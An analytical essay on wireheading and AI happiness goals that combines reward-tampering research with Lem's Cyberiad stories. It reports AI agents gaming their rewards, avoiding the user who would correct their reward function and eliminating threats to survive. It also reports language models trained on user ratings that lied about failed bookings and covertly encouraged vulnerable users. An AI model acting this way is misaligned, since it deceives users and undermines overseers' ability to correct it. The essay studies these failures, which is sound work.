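Let *s* stand for the state of the world, including the people in it. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) separates the reward that a state produces before any interference, which I will write as *q*, from the reward *r* that the agent actually observes:

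*r* = *d*(*q*)

The function *d* represents any change to the reward before it reaches the agent. Normally there is no change, so *r* equals *q*. If the agent rigs its sensor to always report 1, *d* returns 1 for every value of *q*. Agent wireheading means choosing an action because it makes *r* high regardless of the state of the world.

In human wireheading, *d* works perfectly. The agent maximises *h*(*s*), the happiness that people really have in state *s*, as measured by an accurate instrument. It finds that the easiest way to raise *h*(*s*) is to act on people's brains and leave the rest of their lives unchanged. The reading goes up because people are happier, at least in the sense that the instrument measures.

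Suppose the people of a town have an average happiness of 5 out of 10, and an AI that measures their happiness with an instrument has three options. Better housing and clinics would raise the average to 7. Editing the file where the instrument stores its readings would leave people at 5, but the AI would read 10. Electrodes would raise people to 10, and the AI would also read 10. An AI that only maximizes the reading has no reason to prefer electrodes to editing the file, which is much less work.

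Now the engineers protect the file, or build an AI that places no value on false readings. This AI rates editing the file at only 5, because that is how happy the people would be. It rates housing at 7 and electrodes at 10, so it installs the electrodes. The engineers have eliminated agent wireheading, but the townspeople are worse off than when the AI was falsifying its own readings.

### The delusion box

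In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau imagine a *delusion box* that sits between an agent and the world. The box initially passes on everything the agent observes unaltered, but the agent can program it to change those observations. Ring and Orseau ask which of four idealised agents, all with unlimited computing power, would use the box to fool themselves.

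The reinforcement-learning agent programs the box to show it the maximum reward of 1 forever. It only has to be sure enough that the box exists. If *P* is the probability it gives to this, using the box is worth at least *P*. Let *m* be the average reward it would get by honest work. Not using the box is worth at most *P* × *m* + (1 − *P*), even if the agent assumes that a world without a box would pay the full reward of 1. Using the box is therefore the better choice once

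*P* > 1 / (2 − *m*)

If honest work yields an average reward of 0.5, the agent will use the box by the time it is two-thirds sure the box exists. If honest work yields 0.9, the agent may wait until it is about 91 percent sure. A higher reward for honest work can delay the switch, but as long as that reward is below the maximum, a confident enough agent will abandon the work for the box.

A goal-seeking agent uses the box too. Its goal is a pattern of observations, and it can produce that pattern sooner with the box than by changing the world. An agent that tries to predict its next observation uses the box to make its observations monotonous, so that it can predict them without error. Only the knowledge-seeking agent has a reason to leave the box alone. It seeks observations that rule out possible worlds, and it learns nothing about the world from observations it has written itself. Ring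 and Orseau claim only that this agent will not use the box consistently.

They call these results "statements" supported by "arguments", and Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) points out that the arguments are not complete proofs. It also objects that a knowledge-seeking agent is too specialised to be much use to people building AI for other purposes. The objection is decisive for a happiness goal, since an agent whose only goal is to learn has no reason to make anyone happy.

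The self-deluding machine in the town example might be harmless only as long as nobody tried to repair it. Ring and Orseau give a reason for this concern in the second half of their paper, where the environment can also change the agent's code. They argue, for a simplified case, that the best reinforcement-learning agent then behaves exactly like one whose only task is to survive. It already has the maximum reward, so all it can do is make sure that nothing interrupts it. For the goal-seeking agent, they mention hiding, negotiating and "eliminating threats" as possible ways to find safety.

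Ring and Orseau compare the reinforcement-learning agent to a drug user, though one that can still reason and see the world. The comparison makes it easy to imagine that the agent is happy. Daswani and Leike (2015), in *A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, argue that reward is closer to pleasure, and that happiness depends on whether things turn out better than the agent expected. They define it as

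happiness = *r* + *γV*(new) − *V*(old)

Here *V* is the total future reward that the agent expects, before and after its latest experience, and *γ* is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If *γ* is 0.9, an agent that has fixed its reward at 1 forever, and knows it, always expects a total of 10, so its happiness is 1 + 9 − 10 = 0. Building a machine to be happy, like Trurl's Contemplator, is therefore different from building one to maximise reward.

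Daswani and Leike checked the definition against data from a phone game in which more than 18,000 people gambled for points and rated their happiness. It matched the ratings about as well as reward alone did (average correlations of 0.56 and 0.59), and they call the analysis inconclusive. The definition would also make a strange happiness goal for an AI. Electrodes would stop raising the score once people got used to them, but the AI could still score well by keeping everybody gloomy about the future, because anyone who expects less than they get counts as happy. Daswani and Leike describe the same problem in an agent that makes itself permanently pessimistic, so that it is happy at every step but never does anything sensible.

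### Protecting the reward

Everitt and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind, divide *reward tampering* into two kinds. An agent can tamper with its *reward function*, the program that turns information about the world into a reward, or it can feed that program false information.

One example of tampering with the reward function is set in a small grid where an agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds, but the reward function mistakenly starts out rewarding rocks and subtracting points for diamonds. If the agent visits the user's square, the user corrects the mistake. Two other squares let the agent change the two rewards itself. An ordinary reinforcement-learning agent sets both to +1 and collects rocks and diamonds alike.

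One remedy is to make the agent evaluate every possible future with its current reward function, so that it gains nothing by later switching to one that gives higher rewards. But an agent that plans carefully may predict that a corrected reward function would change its future behaviour, so it avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks. Everitt and colleagues therefore also describe an agent that ignores this effect when it plans. It has no incentive to change the settings or avoid the user, and it ends up gathering diamonds as intended.

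In their example of input tampering, the agent has a camera and can tape small pictures of diamonds to the lens. The reward function counts the diamonds the camera shows in the goal area, so the agent covers its view with fakes and goes to the goal area. Their remedy, taken from Hibbard, is to reward the agent for what it believes about the world instead of for its latest picture. An agent that has taped a diamond to its lens still has the information to work out that the goal area is empty. This works only if the reward function can interpret the agent's beliefs correctly.

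These are good answers to agent wireheading, at least on paper. Everitt and colleagues list the assumptions they need and leave practical algorithms to later work. Suppose the designs work, and the engineers give the agent *h*(*s*) as its reward function. The agent compares possible futures by its current reward function, which gives a town full of electrodes a 10. It also believes, correctly, that the electrodes are in place and the people are feeling what the instrument measures. Neither remedy gives it any reason to stop. Everitt and colleagues say that their designs leave open how to specify a good reward function.

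Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, calls the delusion box a precise analogy to the rat's lever. To explain his remedy, he asks why he doesn't become a methamphetamine addict himself. He can predict that the drug would make him stop valuing his health and his wife, and he values them now. This convincingly explains why an agent might refuse to wirehead itself. But Hibbard's refusal depends on what he values, so protection for people would have to come from what the AI values. An AI that valued only other people's pleasure could reason in the same way, protect that value from change, and hand out the drug.

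### Who changes, and what changes

An agent and a person both get from the world to a score in three steps. They perceive something, they value what they perceive, and a report of the result goes to whoever is keeping score. If *p* stands for perception, *v* for valuation and *g* for the report, then

score = *g*(*v*(*p*(*s*)))

The designers hope the AI will raise the score by improving *s*. It can also raise the score by interfering with any of the three functions, in itself or in the people it serves.

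| Who changes | Perception | Valuation | Reported score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent | It tapes pictures of diamonds to its camera | It rewrites the program that assigns rewards | It fixes the reward signal at the maximum |
| The people | It makes them believe that things are going well | It stimulates their pleasure centres, or changes what they enjoy | It makes them smile or give good ratings whatever they feel |

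Everitt and colleagues use "tampering with the reward function" for changes to either the program or its output, so the term covers two cells in the agent's row. The people's row matters more for a happiness goal. Bostrom's frozen smile changes only the report, while his electrodes change how people feel. False beliefs can also produce real happiness for as long as they last, and this group includes the drugs in *The Futurological Congress* that hide the real world from people.

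The table doesn't show which changes are wrong. A doctor who treats someone's depression changes how that person values things, usually at the person's request. A friend who corrects someone's mistaken fear makes them happier by changing what they believe. Human wireheading differs because it makes people happier without regard to the conditions of their lives, so an accurate measurement of happiness can't detect it on its own.

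### When the reward is somebody's approval

Wireheading the agent and wireheading the people it serves are easy to tell apart when the reward comes from a sensor or a computer file. The distinction blurs when the reward is a person's approval. The person perceives what happens, values it and reports a judgment, which the agent receives as its reward, so anything that changes the person can also change the reward. Engineers can't solve this by locking people out of the reward channel, because the channel exists to carry their opinion.

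Everitt and colleagues call it *feedback tampering* when an agent interferes with the human feedback used to train or update its reward function. They also mention a hypothesis that social media algorithms influence users' emotions to get more "likes". If this is true, and the algorithms were supposed to find useful content, the researchers count it as reward tampering by existing systems.

Chatbots offer a more direct test, since developers can train them on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users leave. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, did this with other language models playing the users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to behave safely. After each round of conversations, they made highly rated kinds of reply more likely and badly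 rated ones less likely, then repeated the process with the updated model. They prepared about 128,000 opening situations of four kinds.

In one kind, a user asked the chatbot to book something such as a flight, but the booking tool always failed. The user couldn't see the failure and gave the chatbot bad ratings for admitting it. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip. In another, users told a therapy chatbot about a strong desire to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and approved of replies that encouraged them, so the model learned to give such replies. It also learned to agree with extreme political views, and to leave out the dangers when users were unsure whether to try something harmful. The behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training, and also in larger models from another family, with up to 27 billion parameters.

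At first, every simulated user was "gameable", meaning that they could give harmful replies a good rating. This is unrealistic for therapy, so Williams and colleagues reduced the gameable share to 2 percent. The model still learned to encourage those users, while it gave the other 98 percent appropriate advice. Flattering everyone more would have lowered its ratings from most users, so it could get the best total only by telling the two groups apart, which it did from clues about their character.

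The obvious safeguards worked badly. Williams and colleagues made ordinary safety examples up to 75 percent of the training data, with little effect on the harmful behaviour. Having another model remove harmful conversations before training often helped, but in the booking task the trained model then switched from lying about the booking to subtler attempts to put the user off travelling. Standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy often showed no increase after training. When only 2 percent of users were susceptible to manipulation, the scores did not differ from the original model's.

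Williams and colleagues also let a trained model write out its reasoning before it answered. It nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, even when this meant misreading the user's situation. They warn that this reasoning may not reflect how the model reaches its answer, so it is weak evidence that the model intends anything. But it suggests that we would learn little by asking a system whether it has people's interests at heart.

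These experiments are quite different from Bostrom's scenario. The simulated users have no happiness to raise, so the results concern approval and cannot show human wireheading in the full sense. Williams and colleagues also instructed the simulators to reward bad behaviour, and they admit that the set-up for users who are unsure about trying something harmful is unrealistic. They defend the other set-ups by saying that a small minority of real users may well give similar feedback. They also cite a study by Wen and colleagues from the same year, in which training on human feedback led models to mislead real people about whether the models' answers were correct.

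The conversations were also only one or two exchanges long. When Williams and colleagues tried training over up to ten steps, it became unstable and the model did not become much more harmful. The results don't show that a more capable system would form a long-term plan to change people, let alone operate on them. They do weaken the hope that somebody would notice harmful behavior early, because the model treated most users well and passed the usual tests.

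Real users encountered a milder problem in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it had made the model excessively flattering. OpenAI later said that it had added a training signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which may have weakened the signal that had been keeping sycophancy in check. It had also made other changes, so nobody outside the company can say how much the ratings contributed. Users complained quickly because the flattery was so widespread, and it would have been much harder to catch if the model had flattered only one user in fifty.

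Everitt and colleagues discuss a remedy that seems to suit approval better than a locked channel does. The agent would follow the reward function that people would have given it if it had behaved in some fixed, safe way and left them alone. In the town, praise from people with electrodes in their heads wouldn't count. The AI would have to work out what they would have said beforehand, and most of them would presumably have said no. This helps because the AI would need people's uninfluenced approval, and raising *h*(*s*) would no longer be its goal.

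It would help less with the therapy chatbot. Those users already wanted encouragement when the conversation started, and the model got its good ratings without changing their minds. If the AI had asked them beforehand what they would like to hear, they would have said encouragement.

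## The Contemplator: a machine built to be happy

Anyone an AI tries to make happy will already have wishes of their own, as the users of the therapy chatbot did. In Lem's "In Hot Pursuit of Happiness", the constructor Trurl avoids this difficulty by building a new being whose wishes he can choose.

### Trurl's change of plan

One evening Trurl, in low spirits, visits his friend Klapaucius. Medals, trophies and honorary degrees cover the walls of Klapaucius's study, but Trurl says the two of them have achieved nothing of value. They have made peace between kingdoms and beaten tyrants and bandits, yet they never produced "Absolute Happiness" on any of the planets they visited. He dismisses everything they did for the inhabitants as "makeshift, stopgap, jury-rigged".

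In the English version of Lem's story, Klapaucius answers that any talk of "programming Happiness" fills him with foreboding. He reminds Trurl of the hermit who tried to make the whole universe happy with the drug Altruizine. He says that people can ease the cares of life and see that justice is done, but that no known machinery can create happiness.

Trurl should already know this. In another of the constructor stories, he describes visiting the planet Cretinia, where nobody works and the machines tried to force their benefits on him. He found the planet's last philosopher hiding from the general bliss in a cave, and they agreed that the planet needed enormous shields to keep happiness out and a device to make life less perfect and more complicated. Gräfrath's essay *Futurologie und Pessimismus* (2003), which compares Lem with the pessimist philosopher Arthur Schopenhauer, points out that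 even here Lem's characters want to solve a problem caused by technology with more technology.

Klapaucius doesn't convince Trurl, who wants to bring about perfect happiness at least once. Trurl proposes to build entirely new beings programmed with a single function, to be happy. Klapaucius gives two replies, both of which Gräfrath finds reminiscent of Schopenhauer. Klapaucius asks Trurl to prove that nonexistence is worse in every way than existence, which isn't always pleasant. He also denies that the new beings could make up for past torments, or for the misery that still fills the cosmos, any more than a calm day can undo yesterday's storm.

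A simpler objection is that Trurl's new plan does nothing for the "poor innocents" he met on his travels, though he began by lamenting how little he had done for them. In Bostrom's perverse instantiation, the programmers still want the same thing, but the AI finds something else that fits their words. Trurl instead changes his own goal, within a few pages, from a hard one to an easier one that contains the same word.

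### A machine that enjoys everything

Trurl builds the Contemplator, a machine that delights in whatever it perceives. The story's Polish title, *Kobyszczę*, is a contraction of the machine's full name, which means roughly "happy contemplator of being".

The machine works as planned, but because it delights in everything, it will enjoy an execution as much as a sunset or a heap of gravel. Its happiness therefore carries no information about the world, like a thermometer stuck at 20 degrees. Ursula Le Guin discussed Lem in a 1974 article on the anthology that first printed the story in English, and Rothfork, in *Lem*, quotes her remark that "the center of gravity of Lem's books is ethics". The Contemplator fits that description, because Trurl has made something perfectly happy that cannot tell good from evil.

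In the earlier formula, score = *g*(*v*(*p*(*s*))), the Contemplator's valuation *v* returns the same high value for every perception, so no change to the state of the world *s* can raise or lower the score.

The Contemplator is an example of neither agent wireheading nor human wireheading. It hasn't tampered with its own reward, because Trurl set its valuation before it existed and it never had another one. It would have been agent wireheading if a machine with ordinary tastes had rewired itself to enjoy everything. Trurl also hasn't bypassed the conditions of anybody's life, because he made a new being instead of altering an existing one. Rebuilding Klapaucius as a Contemplator would have been human wireheading, and a machine in "Altruizine" calls changing people's characters to make them happy "psychic murder".

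All three histories could end with the same machine. Someone who thinks only the amount of pleasure matters has no reason to care which one happened. Anyone who objects to wireheading because it overrides what a person already wants has to find some other fault with the Contemplator, or admit that Trurl has wronged nobody.

The Contemplator didn't choose its tastes, but that isn't much of a fault, since evolution and upbringing set people's tastes much as Trurl set the machine's. A person's feelings, however, change with what happens. Pain makes people take their hand off the stove, and grief is part of caring about someone. The Contemplator's feelings don't change this way, so it would be a poor companion and an even worse judge of anything, even if its existence is pleasant.

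The Contemplator may not even count as happy. Once it has learned to expect delight from everything, its happiness is zero under Daswani and Leike's definition, as it is for the agent that has set its own reward to a constant.

### The hedon

Lem gives happiness a unit, the hedon. One hedon is the relief of taking a nail out of one's boot after a long walk.

The definition is a joke about physics, but it has the form of a real unit definition. Physicists once defined the metre by a particular metal bar, and a unit of this kind needs only a repeatable procedure. Anyone with a boot and a nail can produce roughly one hedon. The unit also fits Schopenhauer's view in *The World as Will and Representation* (1819) that satisfaction is only the end of some want or pain.

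The hedon, a unit based on the relief of having a nail removed from one's boot, doesn't suit the Contemplator. A machine that delights in everything would delight in the nail, so removing it would bring no relief. Measuring the machine's happiness in hedons therefore means using a unit defined by the experience of someone who can suffer.

Two papers in the humanities journal of AGH, a technical university in Kraków, take the hedon seriously. *Mathematics as a Tool for Literary Analysis. Measuring Happiness* (2019) began with a search for a measurable definition of happiness. The search led to Lem, who supplies a definition, a unit and a recipe. The paper builds a mathematical model of levels of happiness, which it calls "complete" and describes as the first to implement a definition of happiness from literature. It presents the model as a first step towards making happiness the most important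 factor in work and success.

Five years after the model was claimed to be complete, *Measure happiness* (Sierotowicz and Sierotowicz, 2024) set out to complete and correct it. The paper limits the model to describing how intensely one individual feels happiness in different situations, without comparing the happiness of different individuals. It also uses the structure of Lem's fable to look for the limits of translating a philosophical question into mathematics.

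The limit on comparing people is a serious problem for anybody who wants to give an AI hedons as a goal. Suppose Anna enjoys a good dinner three times as much as she enjoyed getting rid of the nail, so she rates the dinner at 3 hedons. Piotr, who has tough feet and hardly noticed the nail, rates the same dinner at 10. His hedon may be smaller than hers, so the higher figure doesn't show that he enjoyed the dinner more. Adding the two figures to get 13 would be like adding three dollars to ten yen.

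An optimiser told to maximise everyone's hedons needs this sum, so someone would have to fix an exchange rate between Anna's feelings and Piotr's, and another between theirs and the Contemplator's. Sierotowicz and Sierotowicz are right not to claim that the model provides either rate.

### Two ways to maximise hedons

The following example is an extrapolation from Lem's unit, not part of his story. All the figures are invented, and they assume that someone has settled the exchange rates. An AI looks after a town of 100 people, each of whom enjoys 5 hedons a day. It has enough money to carry out one of three plans:

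- It can improve people's housing and company, which would raise each of them to 10 hedons.
- It can build 1,000 Contemplators that enjoy 100 hedons a day each.
- It can put a nail in everyone's boot each morning and take it out each evening, choosing a nail so painful that the relief is worth 10 hedons.

If the AI counts only the relief and ignores the pain, the plans compare as follows.

| Plan | Hedons per person | Total in the town | Average per mind |
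|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Better housing and company | 10 | 1,000 | 10 |
| Contemplators | 5 | 100,500 | 91 |
| Nails | 15 | 1,500 | 15 |

An AI that maximises total happiness builds Contemplators and leaves the townspeople's lives unchanged. With a bigger budget, it would presumably use the materials in their houses to build more. Telling it to maximise average happiness instead doesn't help, because the Contemplators raise the average too.

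A warehouse full of Contemplators would be worse in one respect than Yudkowsky's galaxy of tiny smiley faces. A better way of detecting happiness would rule out the faces, which feel nothing, but it would confirm that the Contemplators are happy, if Trurl has built them properly. The warehouse would be a comic version of what Bostrom calls *hedonium*, matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible.

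Suppose the designers tell the AI to count only the 100 people. It chooses the nails, because relief from pain earns hedons and the AI can cause the pain first. The designers will want to subtract the pain, but the definition of the hedon doesn't specify how much to subtract. If they take off 4 hedons for a day with the nail, each person scores 11 and the nails still win. If they take off 6, the nails score below better housing but still above leaving people alone. The nails score below leaving people alone only if the deduction is more than 10, so the designers have to know beforehand that the pain outweighs the relief.

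They could instead refuse to give the AI credit for ending any pain it caused. It would then have no reason to put nails in boots. But if a longer walk makes the relief greater, an AI that notices a nail it didn't put there gets more credit by waiting from breakfast until evening to mention it.

Daswani and Leike's definition does better here. If people know that the nail will come out in the evening, its removal is no surprise and adds nothing to their happiness. The AI could take the nails out at random times, but then disappointments while the nail stayed in would offset every pleasant surprise. As long as people have accurate expectations, they gain nothing on average. However, the AI could still exploit the definition by keeping everybody pessimistic.

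### The utility monster

The philosopher Robert Nozick used a similar creature to argue against utilitarianism, the view that people should bring about the greatest total happiness or well-being. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he imagined a *utility monster* that gains far more from each sacrifice people make for it than those people lose. If a loaf of bread gives an ordinary person 1 unit of happiness and the monster 100, then under utilitarianism the monster should get the bread. The same reasoning applies to the next loaf and to everything else, until the theory requires feeding everyone to the monster.

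A single Contemplator is very happy, but nothing makes it happier, so it isn't a utility monster. Since it enjoys gravel as much as bread, a utilitarian has no reason to give it bread, and once it exists it would need less from others than any other neighbour.

The problem arises when more Contemplators are built. Each one adds 100 hedons, so the plan to build them can always use more resources, as the utility monster could, even though no individual machine wants anything. Derek Parfit made the general point in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that a vast population can have the same effect as the monster. A very large population is easy to imagine, whereas nobody can really imagine one creature whose life is millions of times better than a human's.

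This difference affects how well the remedies work. One common answer to Nozick is to give less weight to extra happiness for those who already have a lot, which would send the bread back to hungry people. It helps much less when the happiness is spread across a crowd. Suppose the AI counts the square root of each mind's hedons, so that 100 hedons count for 10. The Contemplator plan then scores about 10,200 and better housing about 316. The weighting cuts the plan's advantage from a hundredfold to about thirtyfold, so the AI still builds the machines.

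### Making people happy and making happy people

Whether the Contemplators would fulfil a wish for happiness depends on what the wisher wanted. In 1973 the philosopher Jan Narveson distinguished making people happy from making happy people, and argued that morality requires only the first. On this view, Trurl does no good by building his machine, because nobody would have gone without happiness if he hadn't built it. Similarly, the advanced beings in "Altruizine" don't create a better world from nothing because they see no sense in doing something for creatures who don't exist. Klapaucius's question about non-existence raises a related problem.

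Nearly everyone agrees that it would be wrong to build a machine that suffers agony from the moment somebody turns it on. But the argument seems to rule out any reason to spare this machine, since it doesn't exist when its builder decides, and nobody can supposedly have a reason to act for the sake of beings who don't exist. Narveson's defenders answer that building a suffering machine creates a victim, whereas not building a happy one deprives nobody. Philosophers call this the *asymmetry*. Many people find it intuitive, but nobody has derived it from a theory that most philosophers accept.

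A utilitarian who counts every possible mind rejects the asymmetry and regards the Contemplators as a great good. That view may be correct, but building Contemplators still doesn't fulfill a request for *human* happiness, because they aren't human.

Writing the restriction into an objective is harder. If the AI counts only human beings, it could design children who enjoy everything. If it counts only people who are already alive, it has no reason to keep water drinkable for people living a hundred years from now. The designers probably want it to count people who will be born anyway, but not people it creates to raise the score. Parfit showed why even this is hard to state: any large policy changes who meets whom and when they have children, so an AI that builds a railway also changes which people will be born. The designers would have to rely on the AI's purpose in creating people, which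 they can't infer from the number of happy people it produces.

Trurl avoids most of these problems because he builds his machine by hand and can look at the result. He can see without a theory of population ethics that one delighted machine has not relieved the misery of the planets he visited.

### Societies under a microscope

Trurl next tries whole societies, which he breeds in miniature under a microscope. This is a sensible engineering method because a small society takes few resources to make, he can try many designs, and a failure affects only that society's inhabitants.

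Trurl gives up a good deal of control when he moves from one machine to a population. The Contemplator's happiness depends only on its own construction. In a society, what pleases one citizen may hurt another, so setting each citizen's tastes separately isn't enough. He could make all the citizens enjoy whatever their neighbours did to them, but then he would only have a crowd of Contemplators. If he leaves them able to dislike what their neighbours do, they can quarrel.

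The method also has victims if the tiny citizens can suffer. Klapaucius had said that new happiness doesn't make up for old pain, and each failed society would add to that pain. Bostrom uses the term *mind crime* for a related danger, in which an AI creates conscious minds inside its own computations and mistreats or destroys them while doing its work. The danger is easy to overlook in Trurl's experiments because his test subjects are small enough to study under a microscope.

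### The copy that Trurl could not check

Since his own experiments don't give him the answer, Trurl makes a copy of himself inside a computer and sets it to work on the problem of happiness. The copy deceives him about the work it is supposed to be doing.

Copying a person's wishes doesn't produce an assistant who serves that person. A copy of Trurl might seem the safest possible assistant, because it has all his skill and knows what he means by every word of his instructions, so there is little danger of misunderstanding. But if Trurl wants *himself* to have an easy life and a great reputation, the copy wants them for itself. Trurl wanted someone else to do the tedious part, and his copy would presumably like that as well. They agree about everything in the abstract, but their interests conflict as soon as one of them has to work for the other.

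The usual way to keep an assistant honest is to inspect the work. Suppose that faking a report saves the copy 10 units of effort, while being caught costs it 40. Let *c* be the chance that Trurl catches a fake. The copy gains by lying if

(1 − *c*) × 10 > *c* × 40

which is true whenever *c* is less than 0.2. If Trurl could recognise every fake he looked at, he would only have to inspect slightly more than one report in five.

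Some work is easy to inspect in this way. It takes a while to find two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,633, but anyone can check in a few seconds that 89 times 97 gives the right answer. Trurl, however, delegated his question because he had failed to answer it, so he is badly placed to recognise a good answer, let alone honest progress towards one. If he notices only one fake in ten when he looks, *c* is at most 0.1 even if he inspects every report, and lying is still the better strategy. These figures are also invented, but more inspection helps very little whenever the inspector can't judge what he sees.

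Trurl could have tested a finished recipe for happiness on a new society under the microscope. The test would have been slow, but its result would not have depended on the word of his digital copy. However, it could not have checked a claim that the research was going well and needed more time.

The deception resembles the chatbot's false booking confirmations in the experiment by Williams and colleagues. It also belongs in the table of things an AI can change in people, because the copy changes what Trurl perceives by giving him false beliefs about the research. While he believes them, he presumably feels better about his project. Satisfying a client this way is easier than solving the problem of happiness.

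Trurl's other failures are easier to discover, because he can watch the Contemplator gape at everything and the little societies go wrong under the lens, and then try something else. With the copy, he relies for information on the same mind he needs to check. He finally turns to his dead teacher, Cerebron, who scolds him.

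## Altruizine: making people kind by sharing their feelings

Trurl hears a warning about manufacturing happiness before Cerebron's, in "Altruizine", an earlier story in the cycle. He is pruning a bush in his garden when a ragged robot limps up the road, tied together with string and with an old pot full of holes for a head. At the gate the robot blows four fuses at once and begins to fall apart. Trurl repairs him and asks how he got into such a state. The robot, a hermit called Bonhomius, takes the rest of the story to answer.

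Lem (1965), in *Ciberíada*, the Spanish edition of *The Cyberiad*, gives Bonhomius an honourable motive. After meditating in the desert for 67 years, Bonhomius began to wonder whether his thoughts had ever stopped a single rivet from falling out. He thought that perhaps he should help others before seeking his own salvation. So he left the desert and met Klapaucius, who told him about a journey Klapaucius had made.

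### The Highest Possible Level of Development

Klapaucius had gone looking for the most advanced civilisation in the universe. A neglected philosopher had argued in four volumes that it must exist. He reasoned that most civilisations are middling, while some lag behind and others are ahead. Just as any group of people has a tallest member, one civilisation must have reached the Highest Possible Level of Development. This argument shows at most that some civilisation is ahead of the others, because the tallest person in a group need not be as tall as a person can be.

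Asking for directions was useless, since every civilisation believes it is the most advanced. An old book advised Klapaucius to look for something that couldn't exist, and eventually he found a cube-shaped star with a cubical planet that had metal fittings on its corners. About a hundred inhabitants lay in the sand among straw, waste paper and bits of old wheels, so still that he thought they were dead until he saw one scratch himself. Another had incense burning in his ears and held a mandolin made of sugared biscuit, part of which he had apparently eaten. Klapaucius shouted a greeting, but nobody answered.

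These beings are close to omnipotent, but they do nothing because their efforts to help others have always made things worse. The page on *The Cyberiad* at TV Tropes, a fan-written wiki, quotes one example. One being's grandfather miraculously cured 300 hunchbacks. People took the cure as proof of a bargain with the Devil and boiled 112 of the hunchbacks in oil. Another 30, now fit for the army, died in battle, and 17 died from the shock of their good luck. The grandfather had also given them great beauty, which helped the remaining 141 wear themselves out on the sexual pleasures they had missed, and all 300 were dead within two years.

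The cure straightened every patient's back, so by that measure alone the grandfather had succeeded completely. But almost half of his patients died because of the neighbours' superstition and the army's recruiting rules, which he had not changed.

Altruizine leaves people's characters alone and gives each person a stake in everyone else's happiness. It therefore seems to avoid the story's objections to more drastic methods, which are that remaking people's characters is "psychic murder" and that making a new world from nothing helps nobody who already exists.

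### What the leaflet promises

According to the leaflet that comes with it, Altruizine works on any sentient being made of protein. It copies whatever one person feels into everyone within fifty yards, and walls and fences don't weaken it. A billionth of a gram is enough for hundreds of thousands of people. The discoverer's argument for it runs roughly like this:

1. Whatever one person feels, the neighbours feel too.
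2. Each neighbour therefore gains when that person is happy and suffers when that person is hurt.
3. So each neighbour will wish the others well and hurry to help anyone in pain.
4. A society in which everyone behaves like this will be a compassionate one.

The leaflet states openly that, in the third step, neighbours will help a man who is suffering "so as to spare themselves the pain induced by his". The manufacturer accepts no responsibility if the results differ from the discoverer's claims.

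Bonhomius decides to try the drug on human beings and disguises himself as one. As a robot, he isn't made of protein, so he will never feel its effects.

### The cow and the widow

Bonhomius begins with a village. From the inn he sees everybody run to a barn where a cow is giving birth. Soon the vet comes out howling and holding his stomach, followed by the scullery maids and the innkeeper. They scatter, find that the agony fades at a certain distance, and come back, but the cow's contractions double them up again. This happens several times. Disappointed, he decides to test the drug in a city, where there are no animals.

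He could have learned more from the experiment than he realises. The villagers want to help the cow, and the vet knows how, but he has to stand next to her to do it. There he feels her pain at full strength, so the drug has disabled the one person who could have ended it. The villagers have also discovered that they can escape the pain by running a short distance away. Many people in a city will be in pain, and those around them will have the same reason to run.

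As Bonhomius leaves the village, his case falls open and the wind carries off forty kilograms of Altruizine before he can run a careful second test. At the leaflet's dosage, this is enough for at least four billion billion people. He can only sit in a hotel and wait.

The result is chaos. According to TV Tropes, when one man has a toothache, people nearby tear out the tooth to stop feeling his pain. A crowd chases a widow out of town and throws stones at her because they can't bear her grief. The authorities then arrest Bonhomius, and his plea that he meant well doesn't help him. His condition when he reaches Trurl's gate suggests that he was lucky to get away.

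The crowd partly helps the man with the toothache by removing the tooth that was hurting him, though apparently without asking him first. The widow is left with all her grief, and she is now also bruised and homeless. The people throwing stones at her feel the blows too if she is within fifty yards, but they are evidently willing to bear that for a few moments to be rid of her.

### Ten points of pain

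The leaflet's argument fails because people can also escape a sufferer's pain by forcing him out of range. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a sick man's pain is 10 and the drug copies all of it into his neighbour. If she does nothing, she feels 10. If she nurses him, she spends 3 points of effort and his pain falls to 4, for a total burden of 7. The discoverer is right that nursing him is better for her than ignoring him. But if she spends 1 point of effort to force him more than fifty yards away, she feels none of his pain, and her total burden is only 1.

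The third step in the argument is therefore wrong. The neighbour wants her own copy of the pain to stop, which will happen if the man recovers or if he goes away, and getting him to go away is easier.

The size of his pain doesn't affect this choice. She helps only if the effort of helping, plus any pain that remains afterwards, is less of a burden than getting rid of him. Pulling out a tooth is quick and may leave little pain, so she might help someone with a toothache, but nobody can remove a widow's grief that way.

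This neighbour differs from a woman who hasn't taken the drug but minds the man's pain just as much as if it were her own, wherever he is.

| What she does | Cost to her if the drug copies his pain | Cost to her if she cares about his pain |
|---|---:|---:|
| Nothing | 10 | 10 |
| Nurses him | 7 | 7 |
| Drives him away | 1 | 11 |

The two women behave identically until one thinks of driving him away. If the discoverer had tested Altruizine on people in a locked room, he would have seen what he describes in the leaflet.

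A weaker dose doesn't fix this. Let *k* be the fraction of the man's pain that the drug copies. The neighbour then suffers 10*k* if she ignores him, 3 + 4*k* if she nurses him, and still 1 if she drives him away. Nursing him is better for her than ignoring him only when *k* is more than 0.5, but driving him away is better than ignoring him as soon as *k* is more than 0.1. At any dose between those two, she has a selfish reason to drive him away but none to nurse him, whereas without the drug she would have left him in peace.

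Making the man harder to remove works better. If high walls and a locked gate raise the effort of expelling him to 8, the neighbour nurses him. The drug might therefore do some good among people who can't easily get away from one another, such as parents and small children, though they need it least.

With more neighbours, expulsion starts to look reasonable even to an impartial observer. Suppose 20 people live within range. If nobody does anything, the man and his neighbours feel 10 each, a total of 210. If one neighbour nurses him, all 21 feel 4 each, and her effort brings the total to 87. If they drive him out, only he feels the 10, and the total is 11. The stones would have to add more than 76 points to his pain before nursing him in town gave the lower total. Altruizine has made the man a real danger to other people, rather like someone with an infectious disease.

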